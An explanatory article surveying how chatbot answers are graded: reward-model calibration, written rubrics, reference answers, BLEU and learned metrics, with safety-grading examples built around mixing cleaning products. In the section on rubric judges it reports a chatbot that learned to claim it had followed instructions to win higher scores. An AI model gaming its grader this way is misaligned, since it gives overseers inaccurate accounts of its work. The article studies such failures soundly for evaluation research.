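Reasoning didn't help with safety this time. The single-score model ranked about 96% of familiar safety pairs correctly, more than any other type. It also scored 94.8% on RM-Bench's safety questions, compared with 93.1% for the trained generative model. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues included thousands of safety pairs in training, while Mahan and colleagues trained on general instructions. Having the right training examples may therefore matter more for safety testing than the type of model.

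*Think Twice* (2025) found that reasoning models beat the other types only above about 14 billion parameters, and that some small ones did worse than weak single-score models.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives its preferred answer an 80% chance on each of 100 pairs, it should be right on about 80 of them. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 60 predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and another 40 have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

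In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model on unfamiliar text. The model was trained on English summaries, and they translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. On the English originals, its accuracy was 72.3% and its calibration error was 14.5%. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy slightly, to 70.3%, and reduced calibration error to 10.8%. Translating only the answers lowered accuracy to 65.7% and raised calibration error to 20.0%.

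They also scrambled the text by inserting, deleting and replacing more and more words. When they changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. But good calibration doesn't make a judge useful, since one that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Light scrambling is probably closer to safety testing, because a new chatbot's answers are fluent but may differ from anything in the reward model's training data.

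LeVine and colleagues tried to detect text unfamiliar to a reward model from its scores, assuming that low scores for both answers in a pair suggest unfamiliar material. Given one familiar pair and one with translated answers, the method picked out the translated pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method relies on the absolute level of the scores, which pairwise training doesn't determine. This may be one reason it didn't work better.

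Newer reward models still lose accuracy on preference data that differs from their training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a model trained on HelpSteer3 got 79.3% of pairs right on that dataset but only 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Some of that drop occurs because the Anthropic data is harder to predict. Even a model trained on it reached only 72.6%, so the change of dataset accounts for about 12 points of the drop.

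Calibration is easier to improve than accuracy. *WildReward* uses Platt scaling to convert each score gap into a probability, σ(a × gap + b), where a and b are fitted to data, and reports a calibration error under 3%. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains LLM judges to predict how votes will split, with a penalty based on the squared error of each probability. Judges trained this way on 50,000 prompts with one label each did better than judges trained by a different method on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. The paper attributes this to the wider range of prompts, but the training method may also have contributed.

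A good calibration figure applies only to data like that used to measure it. A team that wants to use a reward model on a new chatbot can have people judge a few hundred pairs of that chatbot's answers and refit a and b. An accuracy of 75% measured on 400 pairs has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Refitting can correct a probability of 90% to 65%, but if D scores higher than C, D will normally stay ahead.

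## Grading against a written rubric

A rubric gives a separate mark for each criterion, so anyone who disagrees with the result can see which criterion or mark caused it. A preference score can put answer D above answer C without showing that D was warmer but weaker on chemistry.

A rubric's extra detail can help even when a question has one correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that checking only the final answer does not assess the reasoning. A rubric can deduct points for a spurious step.

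### Writing the criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a careful way to write a rubric. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing any answers, with only one requirement per criterion. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and removed anything subjective or inessential, which usually left four to six criteria. Some came straight from the prompt, such as "list three reasons". Others followed from the prompt's purpose. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks, even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

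Many researchers write rubrics by comparing good and bad answers and listing the differences. Liu and Wang (2026) object in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that this leaves out requirements that every sampled answer meets or that every one breaks. For example, if all the sampled answers about cleaning products warned against mixing bleach with ammonia, the comparison would give no reason to include that warning in the rubric, and a later answer that omitted it would lose no points.

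But someone who has never seen an answer like D may not think to penalise its mistake. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics that included "pitfalls", or errors to avoid. The chatbot they trained with the rubrics scored 37.2% whether or not the pitfalls were included. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating which errors will matter. A reasonable compromise is to write the criteria from the prompt and then try them on a varied set of answers, as Zhang and colleagues did in spot checks.

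Gunjal and colleagues also recommend criteria that a grader can mark without specialist knowledge. To apply "Does not call any dangerous mixture safe", the grader has to know some chemistry. "Does not say that mixing bleach with vinegar is safe" avoids this problem, but a grader using only that criterion would pass an answer that recommended mixing bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner.

### From marks to a grade

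Here is a short rubric for the cleaning question.

1. Warns that mixing cleaning products can be dangerous: +2
2. Names bleach with ammonia as a mixture to avoid: +4
3. Has clear headings: +1
4. Calls a dangerous mixture safe: −8

Suppose that D, like C, names bleach with ammonia. The totals are then as follows, with a third scoring method in the last column.

| Answer | Lines that apply | Total | Total without line 4 | Share of weights met |
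|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refusal) | None | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| B (vague warning) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 55% |
| C (correct list) | 1, 2 | 6 | 6 | 90% |
| D (friendly, with the vinegar mistake) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | 7 | 69% |

Without line 4, D moves from last place to first. The marks would all be correct, because D does give a warning, name the mixture and have headings, but they wouldn't show that the best-scoring answer could put someone in hospital.

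**Weighted sum.** The last column follows Gunjal and colleagues' method, which divides the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the error. If line 2 is essential, line 1 important and line 3 optional, and line 4 becomes "calls no dangerous mixture safe", the weights add up to 2.9. D gets 2.0, or 69%, and now beats B. The refusal gets 31% just for making no false claim.

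One of Gunjal and colleagues' own rubrics has a similar weakness. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. A formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric awards up to 22 points for including certain things and deducts one point for ignoring the danger. An answer that used the formula correctly, showed the working, included the patient's data and recommended all 780 mEq could still get 10 points.

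A **pass/fail gate** fails any answer that doesn't meet a required criterion, however well it does on the rest. With line 4 as a gate, D fails and the other answers keep their order. But a single marking mistake can decide the result. If a grader marks each of ten required criteria correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an answer that deserves to pass will pass only 82% of the time.

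Liu and Wang count how many hard rules an answer meets, then add a score below 1 for graded qualities such as vividness, so good writing can't make up for a broken rule. But the rules all count equally. If lines 2 and 4 are hard rules, B breaks one by naming no mixture and D breaks one by calling a dangerous mixture safe. D's headings could then put it ahead of B.

**One overall mark.** The judge reads the whole rubric along with the answer and gives a single mark, such as a score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got better training results with this method than with the weighted sum, which they describe as potentially brittle. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but the mark doesn't show how much the judge deducted for the vinegar mistake.

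### HealthBench

HealthBench is a well-known test built on rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations, which cover seven themes and include a "Hard" subset of 1,000. Graders assess answers on five aspects of quality. Gunjal and colleagues report that the test has 48,000 clinician-written criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and that GPT-4 models do the grading.

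The best models' average scores on this test doubled within a year, but the averages hid some weaknesses. The models' worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. An answer to someone with chest pain may be friendly, clear and medically accurate in general but leave out the instruction to call an ambulance. A rubric with a line for that instruction shows the omission, which a single quality score may not reveal.

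Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make LLM judges agree more with medical opinion. For about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, they paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered version. Judges of every size scored the approved answer higher more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. However, an altered answer may be easier to spot than an ordinary bad one, and choosing the better of two answers is a different task from marking each criterion as a physician would.

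### Rubrics written by people and by models

Physicians' time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the rubric. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works using 1,147 pairs of answers, each with one answer that people had preferred. They chose difficult pairs. In some, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. Others required the judge to notice faulty reasoning.

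Each judge worked under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself from the prompt, and with the human-written rubric. This is the share of pairs in which it chose the preferred answer:

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human-written | Gap between the two rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
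| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |

Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because they favoured the more polished answer. Rubrics written by the judges themselves helped every judge, but human-written ones helped far more. Since the judge and the marking procedure stayed the same, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to rubric quality. That seems right for these pairs, though the gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, where the better answer is easier to recognise.

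Generating more rubrics didn't improve Gemini 3 Flash's score, which stayed at about 57%. With two human-written criteria chosen at random, it reached 75.4%. Across five methods of generating rubrics, models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. Some of those extra criteria may have been reasonable, but they took attention away from the ones people considered essential.

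In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the calculation instead, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3%.

The results on safety were worse. With one common method, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of safety pairs using its own rubrics and on 91.3% using human-written ones. There were only about 80 such pairs, but 25.3% is well below chance, so the self-written rubrics were leading the judge to the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models rarely writing a criterion that requires a refusal. If every line of a rubric describes a complete and detailed answer, an answer that complies with a dangerous request will get full marks.

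A reference answer can help a model write a better rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4o-mini to score 16 of its answers to each prompt. They then graded the trained versions on 1,000 HealthBench prompts not used in training.

| How GPT-4o-mini scored answers in training | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| A mark from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
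| A mark from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

When models had a reference answer, the rubrics they wrote were about as useful for training as human-written ones. This result may differ from *RubricBench*'s because a model with a reference can take the important points from it instead of guessing what an expert would care about. Criteria written for each question also worked better than a fixed list of general ones, such as "the response is concise".

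In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with a plain score from 1 to 10, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o-mini scored answers during training and also graded them on HealthBench, so the models may have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is stronger evidence because its questions are multiple-choice and hardly need a judge.

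### Mistakes in marking

Even with human-written rubrics, the best judges in *RubricBench* chose the wrong answer in about 15% of pairs. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge identified that answer B lacked it but still chose B because its explanation was better. Judges also treated a failed essential requirement as just one missed item among several, and some added their own criteria when both answers met every criterion in the rubric. Having the judge mark each criterion separately and a program calculate the total would prevent some of these mistakes.

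Language models are also bad at counting. In an example from Liu and Wang, the prompt required at least 15 uses of the letter p. Answer A had 16 and answer B had 13. Two judges received nearly the same criterion. One ran a short program to count the letters and chose A in all six attempts. The other only read the answers and chose B every time, once claiming that B alone met the requirement.

The judge that counted correctly is part of ReVeR, Liu and Wang's reward model. In ReVeR, one small language model writes a rubric from the prompt, and another, which can run a program, marks each answer separately. Marking every answer five times and averaging the marks raised ReVeR's accuracy on a range of benchmarks from 68.1% to 73.5%, so some of its mistakes were random.

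### Three separate qualities of a rubric judge

Liu and Wang found that the judge with the best rubrics, the judge that agrees most often with people, and the judge that produces the best chatbots can be different.

The rubric writer was first trained to imitate a stronger model, then rewarded for rubrics that led the judge to give the human-preferred answer a higher score. The second stage raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% but made the rubrics less like those of experts. On instruction-following prompts, the share of expert criteria that the rubrics recovered fell from 47.2% to 39.2%.

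The rubric-writing model got no reward when two answers met the same yes-or-no rules, because their scores tied. It learned to write fewer firm rules and more graded qualities, which separate almost any two answers. It replaced specific requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general ones, such as accuracy. This makes sense for picking the better of two answers, but a team testing whether a chatbot follows instructions would want the rule about Spanish.

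A judge's accuracy also didn't predict how useful it was for training. Liu and Wang compared two older rubric judges, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, whose average accuracy was 63.9% and 66.3%. A chatbot that averaged 53.9 across several benchmarks rose to 55.1 when trained with the less accurate judge and fell to 51.8 when trained with the more accurate one. In the second case, the chatbot had learned to praise its own work. On one test, 56 of its 541 answers explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with 1 before training. Such a claim may raise the score from a judge that only reads the answer, but it doesn't affect a word count.

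The second version of ReVeR was less like the experts than the first, but it was not clearly less useful for training. Chatbots trained with it averaged 57.4 under both training methods Liu and Wang tried, compared with 57.9 and 56.6 for the first version. Resemblance to expert criteria probably matters more for testing than for training, because people will read the rubric to find out what the score means.

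### Rubrics for safety

Human votes are a poor way to teach a chatbot when to refuse unless voters have precise instructions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that preference data can make a chatbot too cautious or judgemental in tone. A developer that changes its safety policy may also have to collect new labels.

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of these labels with rules. They broke the desired behaviour down into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "the answer judges the user". A language model decided which statements were true, and the rules ranked the possible combinations of true and false statements. To change the policy, the researchers could then rewrite the rules instead of asking people to vote again. OpenAI said the method had been part of its safety work since the launch of GPT-4, according to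 The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*.

A rubric can also distinguish between degrees of refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a refusal that blocks even safe related requests or scolds the user). Partial compliance scores 2. On the cleaning question, B would probably get 2 and A would get 3. C and D would both get 1, because the scale measures refusal, not truth. A team using only this scale would learn that its chatbot wasn't over-cautious but miss that it had recommended making chlorine gas.

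A rubric with several safety rules needs a weight for each rule. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive these weights from the ratings. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly and low when most of them are the same. Ratings on high-entropy rules were less accurate at identifying the answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 on the full dataset, though this is based on only ten rules.

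*ENCORE* sets each rule's weight in proportion to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of that rule's ratings. If one rule gives 90% of answers the top rating and 10% the bottom one, its entropy is 0.33. If another gives each of five ratings equally often, its entropy is 1.61. With only these two rules, the first would get 66% of the weight and the second 34%.

On the safety part of RewardBench, this method chose the better answer in 88.5% of pairs, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the improvement came from one group of questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer. On harmless questions that only sound dangerous, like the cleaning one, accuracy rose by two points, to 72.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same safety data got 13.6% of those pairs right, so separate rules helped a lot on these questions even without the entropy weights.

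Entropy doesn't measure how serious a violation is. A rule about polite language could get more weight than one about poisonous gas if its ratings were less spread out. A team that wants the poisonous gas rule to count more has to specify that separately, for example by making the rule a gate.

### When the rubric changes

A safety judge may do well with one rubric and badly with another. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this on 520 answers about finance, 312 of which people had labelled unsafe. They changed only the rubric. The first version defined an unsafe answer as one that carries out a specific harmful behaviour, the second as one that violates a stated policy, and the third as one that helps an attacker achieve a malicious goal in finance.

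| Judge | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.62% | 84.23% | 24.61 points |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 63.65% | 87.31% | 23.66 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.19% | 91.35% | 6.16 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.96% | 92.31% | 1.35 points |
| Lim and colleagues' judge | 94.12% | 94.88% | 0.76 points |

The two judges with the largest ranges are specialist safety classifiers, which may have learned one set of rules too closely. But some variation is legitimate, because an answer can violate a policy without helping an attacker. A judge that followed each rubric exactly might therefore change its verdict from one rubric to another, and the fixed labels would count one of the verdicts as wrong.

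Lim and colleagues trained their judge on standard rubrics first, then gradually added rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written for individual answers. Mixing the two kinds from the start made the judge less stable, with a range of 3.60 points, compared with 1.44 for standard rubrics alone. When they reworded the finance rubric's criteria without changing their meaning, their judge's accuracy varied by only 0.19 points. They didn't repeat this test with the other judges, so it doesn't show how much of those judges' variation comes from wording alone. Most of the figures come from single training runs, and the company was evaluating its own judge.

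In one case Lim and colleagues examined, a user asked for a program to flood a bank customer with login requests until the customer approved one by mistake. The answer gave a warning, then a nearly complete program. Four general-purpose models judged it safe, apparently because it was presented as educational. Lim and colleagues require an answer to pass every safety criterion, so one that contains working attack code fails even if it includes a warning.

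These results matter when comparing two versions of a chatbot. If the share of safe answers rises from 88% to 93% but the rubric has also changed, the whole improvement could come from the rubric. Regrading the old answers with the new rubric would show how much of the improvement comes from the rubric change.

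## Checking answers against a reference

The strictest reference checks compare characters or run tests, and the loosest ask an LLM judge whether the answer agrees with the reference. A looser check accepts more wordings, so it passes more good answers but also more bad ones.

### Exact match and program tests

In an exact-match check, the reference is one correct answer. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, comes with an answer key, and a program compares the chatbot's final number with the number in the key. For code, the reference is a set of tests that pair inputs with the outputs the code should produce.

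A plain text comparison with the key rejects a correct answer written in a different form, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5. Checking can also pass a bad answer if two mistakes cancel out or, for code, if the tests omit the inputs on which it fails. The key itself can be wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, reviewed GPT-4's reference answers to 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench. Fifteen were incorrect or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

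An LLM judge can accept a correct answer that is written differently from the reference. A prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for reference-based graders, tells the judge to compare only the final results, ignore details such as units, and not work out the answer itself. A judge following this prompt would accept 1/2 when the reference is 0.5, but it might also accept 5 grams when the reference is 5 milligrams, which would be a serious mistake in a medical question.

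### Instruction checkers

An instruction checker uses the requirements in the prompt that code can verify as its reference. If the prompt asks for at least 300 words, the checker only counts the words, so 300 words of nonsense would pass. A good answer can also fail if the code is too literal, such as when it counts a title as an extra paragraph.

A checker's list of failed requirements can also help a chatbot revise its answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had two small open models revise 1,080 answers to prompts from IFEval, a benchmark with its own instruction checker. The share of requirements met rose by 5.9 percentage points when the models received the checker's list, and by 2.5 points when they were told to revise without any comments. It fell by 14.5 points when they received comments from an LLM judge that had seen the answer but not the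 instructions. Those comments led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. Comments from a judge that had seen the instructions raised the share by 3.8 points, only slightly more than no comments did.

### Word overlap: how BLEU works

BLEU, a metric developed for machine translation, measures how much of an answer's wording appears in one or more reference texts:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

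Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also appear in a reference. Each sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in a reference, so repeating "bleach" ten times doesn't raise the score. The standard version uses sequences of one to four words with equal weights wₙ. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the answer.

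To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only single words and word pairs, so BLEU = BP × √(p₁ × p₂). The reference is "bleach and vinegar are not safe to mix".

- **"bleach and vinegar are safe to mix"** matches on all seven words and five of its six pairs. BP is e^(1 − 8/7), or 0.87. BLEU is 0.87 × √(1 × 0.83) = 0.79.
- **"bleach and vinegar make toxic gas"** matches on three of six words and two of five pairs. BP is e^(1 − 8/6), or 0.72. BLEU is 0.72 × √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.32.

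The dangerous sentence scores higher because it differs from the reference by one word. Adding a second reference, "bleach and vinegar make toxic chlorine gas", would raise the correct sentence's score to 0.76. But it would also raise the dangerous sentence's score to 0.91, because BLEU bases its brevity penalty on the reference closest in length, and that penalty would disappear.

### BLEU against reward models

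BLEU nevertheless matches human votes fairly well. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, sampled 900 pairs of answers with votes from Chatbot Arena. They had language models write reference answers, kept the 889 prompts that every reference model answered, and counted the answer with the higher BLEU score as the winner.

| Method | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
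| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% (75.6% in the paper's introduction) |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU with five references was close to the reward models. Putting BLEU and reward-model scores on the same scale and averaging them gave better agreement than either alone, probably because the two make different mistakes.

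One prompt asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer scored higher because it shared the reference's two language labels and the figure 6.1 billion. Overlap can therefore reflect correct facts and instruction following when they appear as particular words. It works poorly for mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different. It is also less reliable when references are long. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement with votes was 69.5%.

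The result is weak evidence about safety, because some reference models refused certain prompts, and dropping those prompts probably removed many of the sensitive ones. The comparison also measured agreement with votes, not correctness. On questions with definite answers, mostly about finance, Krumdick and colleagues found that even the worst LLM judge with an expert's reference did better than the best word-overlap metric, embedding model or reward model. Without the reference, some LLM judges and reward models did no better than word overlap.

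Chang and colleagues also trained chatbots to raise their BLEU scores. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, while training with the 8-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 45.9. BLEU was up to 48 times faster to compute. The reward model's lead was larger with a smaller Qwen model, but BLEU was slightly ahead with Llama 3.1 8B.

Word overlap did worse in a later experiment. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with ROUGE scores, and the model got 56.4% on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers with GPT-4's. Training with a reward model gave 73.9%, and training with an LLM judge that used references gave 73.1%. The two experiments used different overlap metrics, training data and starting models, so it isn't clear why their results differ. But BLEU's good result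 may not carry over to other settings.

### Learned metrics

A learned metric uses a neural network to compare texts. BERTScore, for example, compares the network's representations of words, so "combine" can match "mix". But it still measures resemblance, so a sentence that drops a "not" from the reference can score well despite meaning the opposite. In *BLEUBERI*, BERTScore agreed with human votes about as often as BLEU did when given one reference answer written by Claude.

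Another option is to use the source text as the reference and check whether each statement follows from it. A network trained for this is called an entailment model. Kumar and colleagues tried one on answers written from retrieved passages. On its own, it found 64% of the errors that people had marked. When they combined its checks in a graph linking each claim to the evidence for and against it, the system found 92.7%, about the same as an LLM judge (91.5%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. On a set of summaries, however, the graph version flagged 92% of the correct summaries because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

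Gehrmann argues that people who build such metrics and people who build reward models rarely learn from each other. To test this, he took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, which gave about 10,000 citations per field and year. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between fields. In reward-model papers, almost 40% of citations were to other work in the same field, compared with 15% to 20% in metrics papers, which also cite work on the task they measure.

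The analysis assigns a cited paper to a field if its title or abstract contains words such as "metric", "reward" or "judge". This test is crude, but samples of 100 and 200 papers gave similar trends. There were too few papers on LLM judges to draw firm conclusions about them.

### Gehrmann's two experiments

The first experiment used RewardBench-M, a benchmark that includes pairs of translations rated by people. Its developers had found that models struggled with the hard pairs, where the ratings were close, and concluded that these needed more sophisticated methods. They hadn't tried a translation metric, so Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 model with 550 million parameters. CometKiwi needs no reference translation because it compares a translation directly with the original. He set it against the two best general models on the hard pairs:

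| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi averaged 77% on translations out of English, compared with 74% for Aya, a model nearly 60 times its size, and 70.5% for GPT-4o. It was well behind both on translations into English. A small specialised metric can therefore be the better judge for some languages, but a team would have to test it in each direction.

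In the second experiment, Gehrmann had LLM judges decide whether articles supported their summaries, using the same instructions as SEAHORSE's human annotators, for 7,793 summaries. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.50 with the human verdicts, and GPT-5 had 0.47. The metric trained on SEAHORSE's own data reached 0.59, as reported earlier, and a general entailment model reached 0.43. The LLM judges' accuracy was between 70.1% and 73.9%.

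Other researchers have found LLM judges ahead of trained metrics in similar tests, and Gehrmann doesn't claim that trained metrics are always better. He considers it unclear whether LLM judges have caught up on this task. Quirks in the annotations may have lowered the judges' scores. The human annotators agreed only 73% of the time, so the trained metric may be ahead partly because it learned their habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both now more than a year old, agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, which suggests that they relied on similar features of the text.

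Both experiments compared specialised metrics with general language models, and neither tested a reward model that gives a single preference score. They therefore support Gehrmann's recommendation to test new judges on both fields' benchmarks more strongly than they support any ranking of reward models against metrics.

### An LLM judge with a reference answer

An LLM judge can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, and a reference gives it facts it may lack. Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models on five sets of human-labelled pairs, using GPT-4o to write most of the references. With references, average accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. Mistral 7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B barely changed, from 85.6% to 85.9%.

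The instructions for using the reference also mattered. Adding a reference to two older prompts, with little guidance on how to use it, improved accuracy by only about 2 points. Shi and colleagues' prompt told the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage content beyond it. The second instruction could lead the judge to penalize a good answer to the cleaning question for naming one more dangerous mixture than the reference did.

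Krumdick and colleagues looked at whether the judge could answer the question itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the researchers added the 40 from MT-Bench with corrected references. Experts marked 1,200 chatbot answers as right or wrong. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when choosing the correct answer from a pair. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

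| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Human-written references helped most where GPT-4o lacked the knowledge. In those cases, using its own answer as the reference made its judgments worse, because it graded correct answers against its own wrong one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found the same pattern and recommends using a judge's own answers as references only when the judge is usually right about the subject.

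Good references take time to produce; each finance question and answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. Having experts check model-written references could save some of this work. On questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa across five judges was 0.61 when the references were expert-verified GPT-4o answers and 0.69 when they were human-written.

### When the reference is wrong

In the same comparison, kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with one taken from an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 when Krumdick and colleagues used references that people had edited to contain a mistake. A convincing wrong reference can be much worse than none, mainly because judges use it to reject correct answers. Sometimes a judge detected the mistake and disregarded the reference.

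Overruling a reference is harmful when the judge's own knowledge is wrong or out of date. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and counted a verdict as accurate only if it followed the reference supplied. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the new reference. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

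A judge like GPT-5 is better suited to a test based on recent facts or a company's current rules. But it is also more likely to follow a mistake in the answer key, so checking the key matters more.

A reference can also be correct but too narrow. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the chatbot sensibly interpreted it differently from the reference. The judge ignored the reference and accepted the answer. That was strictly a mistake, but the answer might have satisfied the user.

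### One correct answer or many

Kumar and colleagues compared checking against a reference answer with checking against the source itself. They asked a judge to find unsupported sentences in news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported sentences the judge flagged and the share of supported ones it left alone, on which guessing scores 50%.

The judge scored 76.9% with only the article, 61.8% with the article and a reference summary, 55.2% with only the summary, and 56.5% with neither. Adding a good summary raised the share of correct sentences it flagged as errors from 31% to 70%. It probably treated any fact missing from the summary as an error, even when the fact was in the article.

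The reference helped on questions with one correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with neither aid, 85.2% with the source material and 91.9% with the reference answer. Some of that advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%).

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many. The summary result comes from one judge and one dataset, and Shi and colleagues found that references helped on open-ended tasks. But the judges in that study compared two answers, which would usually both differ from the reference, so a penalty for differing would partly cancel out.

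Giving a judge the source also helped more than using a more expensive judge. On claims from 11 datasets, three judges had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The document has to match the question. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different question, it raised about 21 false alarms per error-free answer, up from 12 with no source.

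### Which safety questions have a reference?

Many safety questions have no single reference answer because the right response depends on who is asking and where. Gehrmann points out that judgements about refusals and toxic language depend on the application and its policies. A chatbot for chemists can discuss reactions that a homework helper for children should avoid.

Even under one policy, several responses may be acceptable. If someone asks how to make a toxic gas, a chatbot could refuse, explain the danger in general terms or suggest a safe experiment. If the reference answer is a refusal, a judge might mark down the other two for differing from it. No one can list every harmful detail in advance, so a dangerous answer could also pass if the reference doesn't mention the instructions it gives.

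References work better for the following parts of a safety test.

Bleach and vinegar give off chlorine whatever the policy, but an answer's score still depends on the scoring rule. A check for false statements would pass A, the refusal, and B, the vague warning, because neither contains a false claim. A check that counted how many dangerous mixtures an answer named would fail both, but it might give D most of the points.

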